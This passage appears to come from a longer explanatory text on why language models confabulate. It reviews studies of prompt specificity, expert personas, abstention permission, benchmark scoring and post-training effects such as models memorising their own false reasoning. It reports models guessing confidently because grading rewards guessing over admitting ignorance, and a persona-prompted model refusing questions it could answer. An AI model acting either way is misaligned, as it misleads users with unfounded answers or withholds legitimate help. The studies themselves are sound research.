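Questions that named a person, organisation or place were no less likely to get false answers than those that did not. A name does not make a question specific if several people share it, and it does not help if the model has learned nothing about the person named.

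In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a small language model to find underspecified questions in four test sets. It flagged 16% to 53% of the questions, depending on the set, but agreed with expert labels only 77% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the flagged questions, and each model answered the questions the other had rewritten.

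Scores rose in seven of eight comparisons. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, GPT-4o's score for matching the expected answer rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. The exception was Gemini on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that already contain most of what a reader needs.

These gains are an upper limit, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, because the rewriting model could see the correct answers, which a user asking the question wouldn't have. Higher scores also don't always mean truer answers. GPT-4o answered the question in the paper's title with Leicester City, but the expected answer was Manchester City. "The Championship" is also the name of English football's second division, where Leicester has played, so GPT-4o's answer may have been correct under a different reading of the question.

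In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) instead removed information from the prompt. They wrote two versions of each of 142 factual questions, one complete and one without the referent, the name or description that says whom or what the question is about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The expected answer stayed the same, so differences in difficulty between questions could not explain the result.

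Five open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, answered both versions at a temperature of zero:

| Outcome | Complete question | Referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification, or refusal | 1.7% | 33.7% |

When the referent was missing, the share of wrong answers among those the models gave rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. But the models asked for clarification a third of the time, so wrong answers became slightly less common as a share of all questions. The main effect was fewer correct answers. The error rate among answers rose from 41.7% to 60.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 40.7% to 43.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

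Nearly half of the answers to incomplete questions were still correct. Some of these questions contained strong clues, and a model can also guess the most common answer of the right type. The error rate on complete questions is high partly because 14 of the 142 referred to answer options that the models weren't given. Without those 14, the error rate among answers was 34.1% for complete questions and 48.8% for incomplete ones.

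Most of the wrong answers (75.3%) had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions included a note that something was missing or a statement of the model's assumptions. The system prompt may have contributed to the lack of warnings, as it instructed the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and included nothing about asking for clarification.

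"Who is Daniel Kokotajlo?" is incomplete in a less obvious way, because two men have that name. Adding "the AI researcher" would complete the question, and Sadi and colleagues' results support this kind of change best.

### The same question in other words

A user can also reword a question without changing its meaning. *Exploring the Relationship between LLM Hallucinations and Prompt Linguistic Nuances* (Rawte, Priya and colleagues, 2023), an early study of prompt style, used 2,500 New York Times tweets as prompts for 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It found fewer hallucinations after more formal and more concrete prompts, but the results for readability were mixed. The tweets differed in subject as well as style, so formality may not have been the cause.

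The paper's example of a better prompt shows how easily a change in style can also change the content. The original question was who owned the ships in the Boston Tea Party, and a model's answer was that they were British. The improved question was which American merchant owned the ship Dartmouth, and the answer was Francis Rotch. The second question is more concrete, but it also includes the fact that the owner was an American merchant, which the first answer got wrong.

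To study the effect of wording alone, a researcher has to know that the model could have answered correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested each of three open models for this: Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which have 7 to 9 billion weights. Each model answered every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. The researchers counted a model as knowing the answer if all six responses were right, and as not knowing it if all six were wrong. They set aside questions with mixed results, which made up less than 6% of the total.

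The models had the knowledge to answer about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and about a third of those from Natural Questions. Simhi and colleagues put different text in front of these questions and counted how many answers became wrong. Some of this text was an instruction to be completely truthful, and some imitated a personality, such as a nervous user who says "um" a lot. The third and most elaborate kind was a story, with deliberate typing errors, about two students named Alice and Bob. Bob is the weaker student, needs only half marks to pass, and is better off guessing than leaving a blank. A fourth kind imitated ordinary requests.

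These are the shares of known questions that the models now got wrong, from the best model to the worst:

| Text before the question | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Personality | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice and Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

Even an instruction to be truthful could change a right answer to a wrong one. Llama correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but its answer changed to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

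This doesn't mean that asking for the truth is harmful. The models had already answered all of these questions correctly six times out of six, so the new prompts could introduce errors but had none to correct. The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, which may account for some of the errors. The differences between the rows are more informative, and they are small. Typing errors, low expectations and encouragement to guess together added at most about three and a half percentage points to the error rate after an ordinary request.

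Which questions went wrong varied more than how many did. Any two kinds of added text shared only 29–47% of the questions that either caused a model to get wrong. The overlap between two models was even smaller, at 9–16%. A wording that helps a model get one fact right may therefore make it get another wrong, and advice that works for one model may fail for another.

The split between having and lacking knowledge depends on the six-answer test, so Simhi and colleagues checked it by steering the network directly. They recorded the network's internal values when it gave false answers and when it gave true ones, and averaged each set. They then moved the values for a new question from the false average towards the true one:

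new values = old values + α × (average for true answers − average for false answers)

where α sets the strength of the push. The push contains no information about the answer to any particular question, so it should help only if the model has already stored that answer. It corrected 13–21% of the errors on questions that the models had the knowledge for, compared with 5–7% on the others. The gap supports the split, although the second figure suggests that six wrong answers do not always mean that a fact is missing.

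Depending on the model, the questions and the confidence measure, 9–43% of the errors on known questions had high confidence. The researchers measured confidence in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token and semantic entropy, and chose the thresholds that best separated true answers from false ones. If a model gets 10% of known questions wrong, it gives a confident false answer to about 1–4% of them all.

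Rewording may recover Monperrus's university, but if two wordings produce two universities, the user still has to find out which is right.

### Playing the expert

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published advice or examples that give the model a role, such as "You are a world-class Python developer". Under the mixture formula, such a role should increase the share of expert text, much as mentioning an award seemed to improve GPT-3's stories.

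*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on difficult exam questions: 198 from doctoral-level science and 300 from engineering, law and chemistry. Six models from OpenAI and Google answered each question 25 times under each prompt. The roles in the prompts included a world-class expert in physics or law, a layperson, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

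On the science questions, no expert role reliably improved any model's accuracy, whether or not the expert's field matched the question. On the other set, expert roles helped only one of the six models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved by 8.9 percentage points as an engineering expert. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash did not improve. Its only significant gain on the science questions came from playing a young child who sometimes mixes things up. With so many combinations of model and role, a few odd results like this are expected.

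Telling a model to answer as someone who knows little often lowered its accuracy. On the science questions, o4-mini did worse as a layperson, a young child or a toddler. A model can evidently imitate someone who would answer less accurately than it normally does. There may be less to gain from the expert role because a chat model already answers exam questions as accurately as it can, and the role adds no facts.

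An expert role can also stop a model from answering. When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a role from an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of about 11 of 25 attempts, usually citing a lack of expertise. These refusals fit the role but were unrelated to what the model had learned.

Expert roles lowered accuracy more in Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short description of an expert and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least three with two dice as 35/36. When given the role of a maths expert, it counted nine ways to roll less than three instead of one.

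But the same roles improved other parts of the models' work. On a test of open-ended answers that another language model marked out of ten, long descriptions of an expert raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and by 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. On one test, giving a model the role of a safety monitor raised the share of harmful requests it refused from 53.2% to 70.9%.

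Hu and colleagues suggest that giving a model a role draws on what it learned in post-training, such as format, tone and when to refuse, but interferes with recalling facts it learned in pretraining. The results for longer descriptions fit this idea, since they improved style and safety more but also harmed recall more. The researchers did not look inside the networks to test it.

A remedy called PRISM uses expert roles selectively. The model answers practice questions with and without an expert role and judges which answer is better. It then learns to imitate the expert-role answers it judged better, and a small switch turns this behaviour on only for requests where it is likely to help. In its developers' tests, PRISM improved style and safety without lowering accuracy on factual questions.

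A prompt that begins "You are an expert biographer" would probably improve a biography's structure and tone in the same way. None of these experiments tested biographies, but they give no reason to expect more accurate dates. A more professional style could also make readers less likely to doubt the invented dates.

Users sometimes describe themselves in a prompt instead of describing the model. When Sadi and colleagues had their five models answer 50 harmless medical questions, the answers averaged 188 words if the user gave no identity and 259 to 268 words if the user claimed to be a patient, a physician or a researcher. The study measured length here, not accuracy, but a longer biography gives the model more room to invent details.

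### "Yo be real"

Models also seem to guess because nothing in the prompt suggests that they can do anything else. In the 2020 blog post *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, the programmer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 some absurd questions. It answered that the sun has one eye, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 was not quite able to call a question nonsense or say "I don't know".

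Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied on Twitter that the problem was the text before the conversation, because GPT-3 was only continuing it with what the AI character would probably say. He added two examples and an introduction describing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 then objected to nonsense questions.

Arram Sabeti tested the trick in another blog post, *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. When he asked how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 gave the token "yo" a probability of 36% and the next most likely token, "A", 17.5%. When he forced GPT-3 to begin with "A", it wrote that a quoit has two bonks. The introduction had only made the objection more probable, and GPT-3 could still produce the invented answer.

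With a longer list of examples, GPT-3 objected to 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. At first it objected to a question about how a hard drive works, apparently because every example that began with "How" was nonsense. It answered correctly after Sabeti added two sensible examples that began with "How", so it had learned partly from how the examples were worded.

GPT-3 did worse on questions that make sense but that nobody could expect it to answer. It called half of these nonsense, including one about the password to Larry Page's email. It answered others, predicting for example that the New York Yankees would win the World Series in 2055. Questions about unknown people resemble this group, since "Who is Ilario Pestovane?" is a sensible question.

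A LessWrong user called rictic reported success with a prompt for getting GPT-3 to identify nonsense questions. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) therefore added a third option to the prompt, telling GPT-3 to say "I don't know" if a question was meaningful but it did not know the answer.

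GPT-3 used all three options and did better than chance, but it was unreliable. It answered "I don't know" when Davis asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It gave real answers to only seven questions and got five right. It correctly answered that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, but then wrongly gave the same answer for 7 April.

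Davis also asked GPT-3 some of the questions with rictic's original prompt, which did not mention "I don't know". With that prompt, GPT-3 gave wrong answers to the questions it had declined with the new one. The sample is tiny, but here permission to say "I don't know" replaced false answers with honest ones, though GPT-3 also left some easy questions unanswered.

A simple model shows why permission has both effects. Suppose that the model computes the odds that it will answer instead of abstaining, and that permission divides these odds by 50. The numbers are invented:

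| Question about | Odds of answering, no permission | Odds of answering, with permission |
|---|---|---|
| A famous person | 1,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| An obscure person the model has learned about | 20 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 |
| A person it has never read about | 5 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| A person whose name strongly suggests a false answer | 200 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

With greedy decoding, the model answers whenever the odds are above 1 to 1. Permission stops it from inventing a life for the person it has never read about, but also from giving a true answer about the obscure person. It still gives the strongly suggested false answer. In a real model, permission would not change the odds by the same factor for every question, but the problem remains as long as the model is more likely to give some false answers than some true ones.

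DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Adam Kalai even when it had permission not to answer. In *HACK*, errors on known facts persisted under a group of ordinary requests, one of which told the model not to speculate or include anything it was unsure about. Simhi and colleagues also compared ways to make models abstain when they would otherwise give a false answer with high confidence despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. Prompts that encouraged truthfulness or abstention worked worst, and classifiers that used the network's internal values worked best. An instruction to leave out anything uncertain is unlikely to make a model drop an answer to which it assigns a high probability.

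The models that Sadi and colleagues tested asked for clarification a third of the time without permission, so permission may help current chat models less than it helped GPT-3. None of these studies tested current chat models on the same obscure people with and without permission, which would measure the benefit for biographies directly. Giving permission takes one sentence, and the main risk is that the model declines some questions it could have answered correctly.

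### Three prompts about Ilario Pestovane

A prompt can set the kind of text the model writes, make clear which person the user means, and supply facts, but it cannot produce a fact that is in neither the prompt nor the model. Pestovane does not exist, so the model has no facts about him to recall, and his case lets us separate the effects of the prompt from what the model knows.

Suppose a user writes, "Summarise the career of the marine biologist Ilario Pestovane in five sentences." By Watson and colleagues' standard, this is a better prompt than "Who is Ilario Pestovane?", since it states the task, the scope and the profession. But the model will probably just write a different false biography, describing a marine biologist instead of a composer, perhaps with a doctorate from a university near the sea. The new prompt also assumes that Pestovane exists, which may make the model less likely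 to question it. Stating the profession could correct an answer about Daniel Kokotajlo, because two real men have that name, provided that the model has learned something about the researcher.

The prompt "Who is Ilario Pestovane? If you have no information about him, say so" is less specific, but it is more likely to get a true answer. The best possible reply is that the model does not recognise the name. The prompt adds no information about him, so it would help only by making it easier for whatever signal the network has for an unfamiliar name to affect the reply.

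The user could also write, "Ilario Pestovane is a character in my novel. He was born in Trieste and repairs clocks. Where was he born?" The model can then answer correctly because the user has supplied the fact. Supplying text usually helps a lot, as it did in the test about pairs of scientists. In Watson and colleagues' data, 8.0% of questions with a passage containing the relevant information were risky, compared with 44.5% of open questions without one, although the two sets of questions differed.

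The model relies on the user to get the facts in the prompt right. If the user had mistakenly typed Turin instead of Trieste, the model would have no way to notice. And if the next question is where Pestovane learned to repair clocks, the prompt doesn't contain the answer, but the model could easily guess a workshop in Trieste because the prompt mentions that city.

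## How does chat training change the answer?

A model's weights determine the distribution of its answers to a prompt, and post-training changes those weights. Given the same question, a base model can invent a biography while the chat model built on it answers "I don't know." Training a model to answer this way doesn't require teaching it new facts, so post-training could in principle remove most confabulation.

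Chat-trained models still make up answers. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One real organization with those initials is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

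### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues offered an explanation in 2025, in the second half of the paper that traced false statements to pretraining. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Guessing is therefore never worse on average than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right. A randomly guessed birthday, for example, scores an average of 1/365 of a point.

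A penalty of k points for each wrong answer changes this. The expected score of a guess becomes

p − k × (1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1, guessing pays if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. Take a real person with a name like Ilario Pestovane's, and use the invented probabilities from before, 80% for "Italian" and 2.4% for "born in Naples":

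| Reply | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Italian" | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| "Born in Naples" | 0.02 | −0.95 | −2.90 | −8.76 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest-scoring biography fills in every detail when there is no penalty, but with a penalty of 1 or 3 it gives the nationality and leaves out the city.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that makes a model more honest can appear to make it worse. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

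The 2026 paper tested this on four larger models. In one condition the model simply answered. In the other it answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. These percentages follow from the scores published in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and may be off by a point or two because of rounding:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
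|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check cut wrong answers by a third for Claude Opus 4.5 and by about two thirds for the other three models. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

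The researchers propose stating the scoring rule in each question, as some human exams do, and adding these questions to the benchmarks on which developers already compete. They think another specialised hallucination test would change little while the main scores still reward guessing. When they told the four models the rule, the check raised the score at every penalty they tried, including zero.

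The argument shows that guessing raises scores, but not how much of the guessing in chat models comes from grading. Base models also guess, without any benchmark to reward them.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

The remedy also assumes that a model can apply the rule once the prompt states it. The four large models abstained more as the penalty rose. But without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

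Smaller models hardly responded to the scoring rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, each at three training stages. The prompts offered partial credit for abstaining, which gives the same confidence thresholds as a penalty for wrong answers. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

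The models were not applying the threshold, although the result looks like caution. With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a stricter rule should have raised it. Moon also showed the models one of their own answers, told them how likely it was to be right, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. In eight other open models with up to 32 billion weights, the stricter threshold changed abstention by less than five points when the extra line was present.

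A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon had the models estimate whether their own answers were true, corrected these estimates using questions with known answers, and released an answer only if the corrected estimate passed the threshold. The program released 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But the correction did not always carry over to new questions. When Moon fitted the correction to trivia questions and applied it to a set that ranged from popular to obscure subjects, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than the plain "I abstain" line.

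Training a model to follow the rule had mixed results. Moon trained a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to at least 93%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, but adding the same sentence still removed this caution.

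These results are evidence against the idea that stating a penalty is enough to make existing models careful. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if developers built models to score well under such rules, which is the change Kalai and colleagues want. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a training method meant to make models abstain according to a threshold in the prompt. An earlier method by other researchers had failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds.

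Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary users rarely state a threshold, and that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories that leave no room for "I would guess Italian". Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* quotes a commercial objection from Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield. He thinks the extra computing needed to judge uncertainty is worthwhile in critical business systems. Consumer products dominate the market, though, and he thinks their users want confident answers to any question.

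### True examples that teach false answers

Grading affects which models developers keep, but the examples used in post-training affect the guesses more directly. These examples can do harm even when all of them are true.

Fine-tuning examples may contain facts that the base model never learned. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model cannot easily learn to produce the right answer to each of these unfamiliar questions. It can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions look like in general. The result is a "blind guess", the one distribution that does best across all the unfamiliar examples:

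P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ loss(P, target of example i)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples only. In ordinary fine-tuning, P_unf is simply the mix of answers that those examples contain.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2, each with 7 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions. For the first copy, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, half were B and half were C. Both models tended to predict the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

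In one experiment with open-ended trivia questions, researchers replaced the training answers to questions unfamiliar to the model with "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. Another model saw just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were not linked to unfamiliar questions, and how often it abstained did not depend on whether it knew the subject. The number of refusals in the training data therefore matters less than which questions they are paired with. Even well-placed refusals may not be enough, since refusal training worked less well in Wang and colleagues' experiments when surnames predicted the answers.

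The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts instead of giving it answers to copy. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random choice among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but abstained on them when abstaining scored 0.

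Suppose a developer hires people to write accurate, detailed biographies of obscure scientists as sample responses. If the base model has learned nothing about these scientists, fine-tuning teaches it to respond to an unfamiliar name with a detailed biography, so it writes one for Ilario Pestovane.

Kang and colleagues tried to teach the opposite habit by scoring each biography +2 for every true claim and −3 for every false one. Including a detail therefore raises the expected score only if the detail is more than 60% likely to be true. Checking every biography during training would have been slow and expensive, so they trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the score.

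The reward model had a similar problem with unfamiliar facts. One version learned from biographies written by GPT-3.5, which contained true details that the reward model could not identify as true, so it learned to give unfamiliar details high scores whether or not they were accurate. Another version learned from biographies written by Llama 2 itself. In these, the details about unfamiliar people were mostly false and had low scores, so the reward model learned to score unfamiliar details low.

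An automatic fact-checker rated 47% of the facts in biographies as true after ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with the first reward model and 64% with the second. The model trained with the second also wrote far fewer false facts without losing true ones. More than a third of its facts were still rated false, but Llama 2 is an old and small model, and the researchers tuned it for this one task.

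### False facts from the model's own reasoning

In Kang and colleagues' account, the unfamiliar material comes from outside the model. Atmakuru and Goyal (November 2026) found in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* that models also learn false facts they generate themselves.

Developers usually train reasoning models by scoring only the final answer. In GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times. If an answer scores above the average for that question, training makes all of its tokens more probable, including those in the reasoning. In the paper's illustration, a model asked to name a mountain writes that Everest is in Arizona, retracts this, and ends with the right answer, Mount Everest. The reward for the right answer also makes the sentence about Arizona more probable.

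Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen and OLMo families, with up to 30 billion weights, on 3,609 questions from each of two sets. One set was general trivia, and the other was about articles and stories that the researchers had first taught the models. They used GPT-4.1-mini to find false claims in the reasoning behind correct answers, then turned each false claim into a multiple-choice question with the claim as one of four options. Their memorization score for a claim is

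m = (average recall after the model wrote the claim) − (recall just before)

where recall is 1 if the model picks the false claim and 0 if it does not. For comparison, they collected false claims from the models' reasoning about other questions, which they never used for training.

Recall of the rewarded false claims rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for the comparison claims. The rise appeared in all six models and on both sets of questions. It was as large for claims the model had retracted as for claims it had not. When "None of the above" was the correct option, models chose it 7.23 points less often after training had rewarded the false claim.

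A five-point increase is small for any one claim, but 27% to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained something false. The effect also persisted through a second round of training, and a standard penalty for drifting from the original model reduced it by only about half a point.

Harder questions had the largest effect. This may be because GRPO scales rewards by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. A correct attempt gets a weight of about 2.65 if it is the only one right out of eight, but only 0.38 if seven are right. Any false claims in the single correct attempt therefore get seven times the boost. Questions about obscure people are likely to be among the hard ones. If a model considers Lille and Bordeaux before settling on Rennes as someone's university, it could link that person more strongly to all three after training.

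Picking a false claim from a list is easier than writing it unprompted, and Atmakuru and Goyal do not treat their scores as rates of false statements in ordinary answers. But they also found that models became more likely to write the claims. Reasoning still helps models recall stored facts, and the side effect comes from rewarding it without checking it.

### Evelyn, born in 1985

When a prompt leaves the details of a life open, a chat model often fills them in with the same few choices. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) gave the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 the same prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, asking for a random biography of a notable fictional person. Although the one example in the prompt was a male neuroscientist born in 1960 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, nearly all the people the model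 described were women, and three quarters were born in 1985.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to spread its probability more evenly. One version practised on other tasks, such as picking random numbers, fruits and first names. Another practised on 210 short profiles with a balanced mix of genders, birth years and birthplaces. These are the most common values in each set of 1,000 biographies:

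| Detail | Original chat model | Tuned on other tasks | Tuned on balanced profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | Evelyn (284) | Luna (32) | Hava, Maria, Juan (14 each) |
| Gender | Female (966) | Female (762) | Female (487) |
| Birth year | 1985 (764) | 1985 (211) | 1921 (39) |
| Birthplace | Paris (305) | Mumbai (35) | Choloma, Honduras (16) |
| Career | Astronaut (211) | Astronaut (96) | Architect (140) |

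Such narrow habits would be a problem for anyone who tries to detect made-up facts by comparing samples. Two biographies drawn at random from the original model would give the same year of birth about 59% of the time, even though there is no true year.

Zhang and colleagues did not run the biography test on the base version of Llama 2, so their results don't show whether chat training causes this. They also note that GPT-2, which had no chat training, strongly favored some numbers when it completed a sentence about the roll of a 20-sided die.

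Newer chatbots have their own recurring character, Elias Thorne. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* reported that he appears in stories from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and others as a lighthouse keeper, a clockmaker or a librarian. Daniel May, a software engineer, had noticed that people hardly searched Google for the name until late 2025. By mid-2026, Elias was also appearing in self-published books, on YouTube and on fake news sites.

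Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from small models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using five plain prompts such as "Write a story." They found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories and "Elias" in 26.5%. They counted first names only, so they did not measure how often Elias had the surname Thorne.

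They then looked for the source in the public training data of OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's model. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, compared with 2.7 in recent novels, 4.0 in the fiction OLMo saw in pretraining and 52.7 in the stories it saw in post-training. Of the 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. That share rose from 3.0% in the first stage of post-training, where the model imitates sample responses, to 8.0% in the stage that uses preferred responses and 10.9% in reinforcement learning.

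So the words are most concentrated in the later stages of post-training, but even there they are far rarer than in the output. Nobody has shown why a small minority of the training stories became the usual output. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that many of the other stories contain copyrighted characters or adult content, which training teaches models to avoid, and that models produce lighthouse stories because those are the safest ones left. They leave this for future work. One test would be to remove the 3,053 stories, repeat the post-training and see whether Elias disappears.

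*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that any single dataset is responsible. Its human judges found model-written stories much more alike than human-written ones, across model families, sizes and types of post-training. Telling a model what to avoid, or raising the temperature, did little to reduce the similarity.

Elias shows that the details a chat model writes most often need not be the most common ones in its training text, so base rates cannot explain every invented detail. Elias is not a confabulation, though, when a user has asked for fiction.

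### With and without web search

Chat models vary widely in how often they admit that they don't know. Among the four in the SimpleQA test, the share of questions declined ranged from 1% for Gemini 3 Pro to 33% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, got 57% of the questions right on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis, which was the highest score at the time. When the model did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten instead of abstaining, according to the website Live in the Future. That implies that it was wrong on a little under 40% of all questions and declined only about 5%.

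So greater knowledge had not made models more likely to abstain. These figures predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, which may behave differently. They also come from general questions, and models could do better or worse on little-known people. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 made no errors in their biographies of Monperrus, although each got at least 30% of SimpleQA wrong.

With web search, the program puts the text of the pages it finds into the prompt, so the model can copy a birthplace from a page instead of recalling it. Kalai and colleagues report that some models now reach nearly 100% on simple tests such as SimpleQA. Search probably accounts for much of the gap between those scores and the 37% to 71% in the table.

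Search helps only if the chatbot uses it. None of the three models that gave a wrong title for Adam Kalai's dissertation had searched the web, even though the right title is on record. Some facts also aren't on any web page. As Kalai and colleagues point out, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing, so how the model was trained to handle unfamiliar questions matters again.

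A search can also return the wrong person. Pages about Daniel Kokotajlo the filmmaker and Daniel Kokotajlo the researcher both match the name, and a model that merges them could write a biography of a man who doesn't exist, with a source for every sentence. Text copied from a page is only as reliable as the page. A search for Elias Thorne may now turn up books and news stories about him that chatbots wrote.
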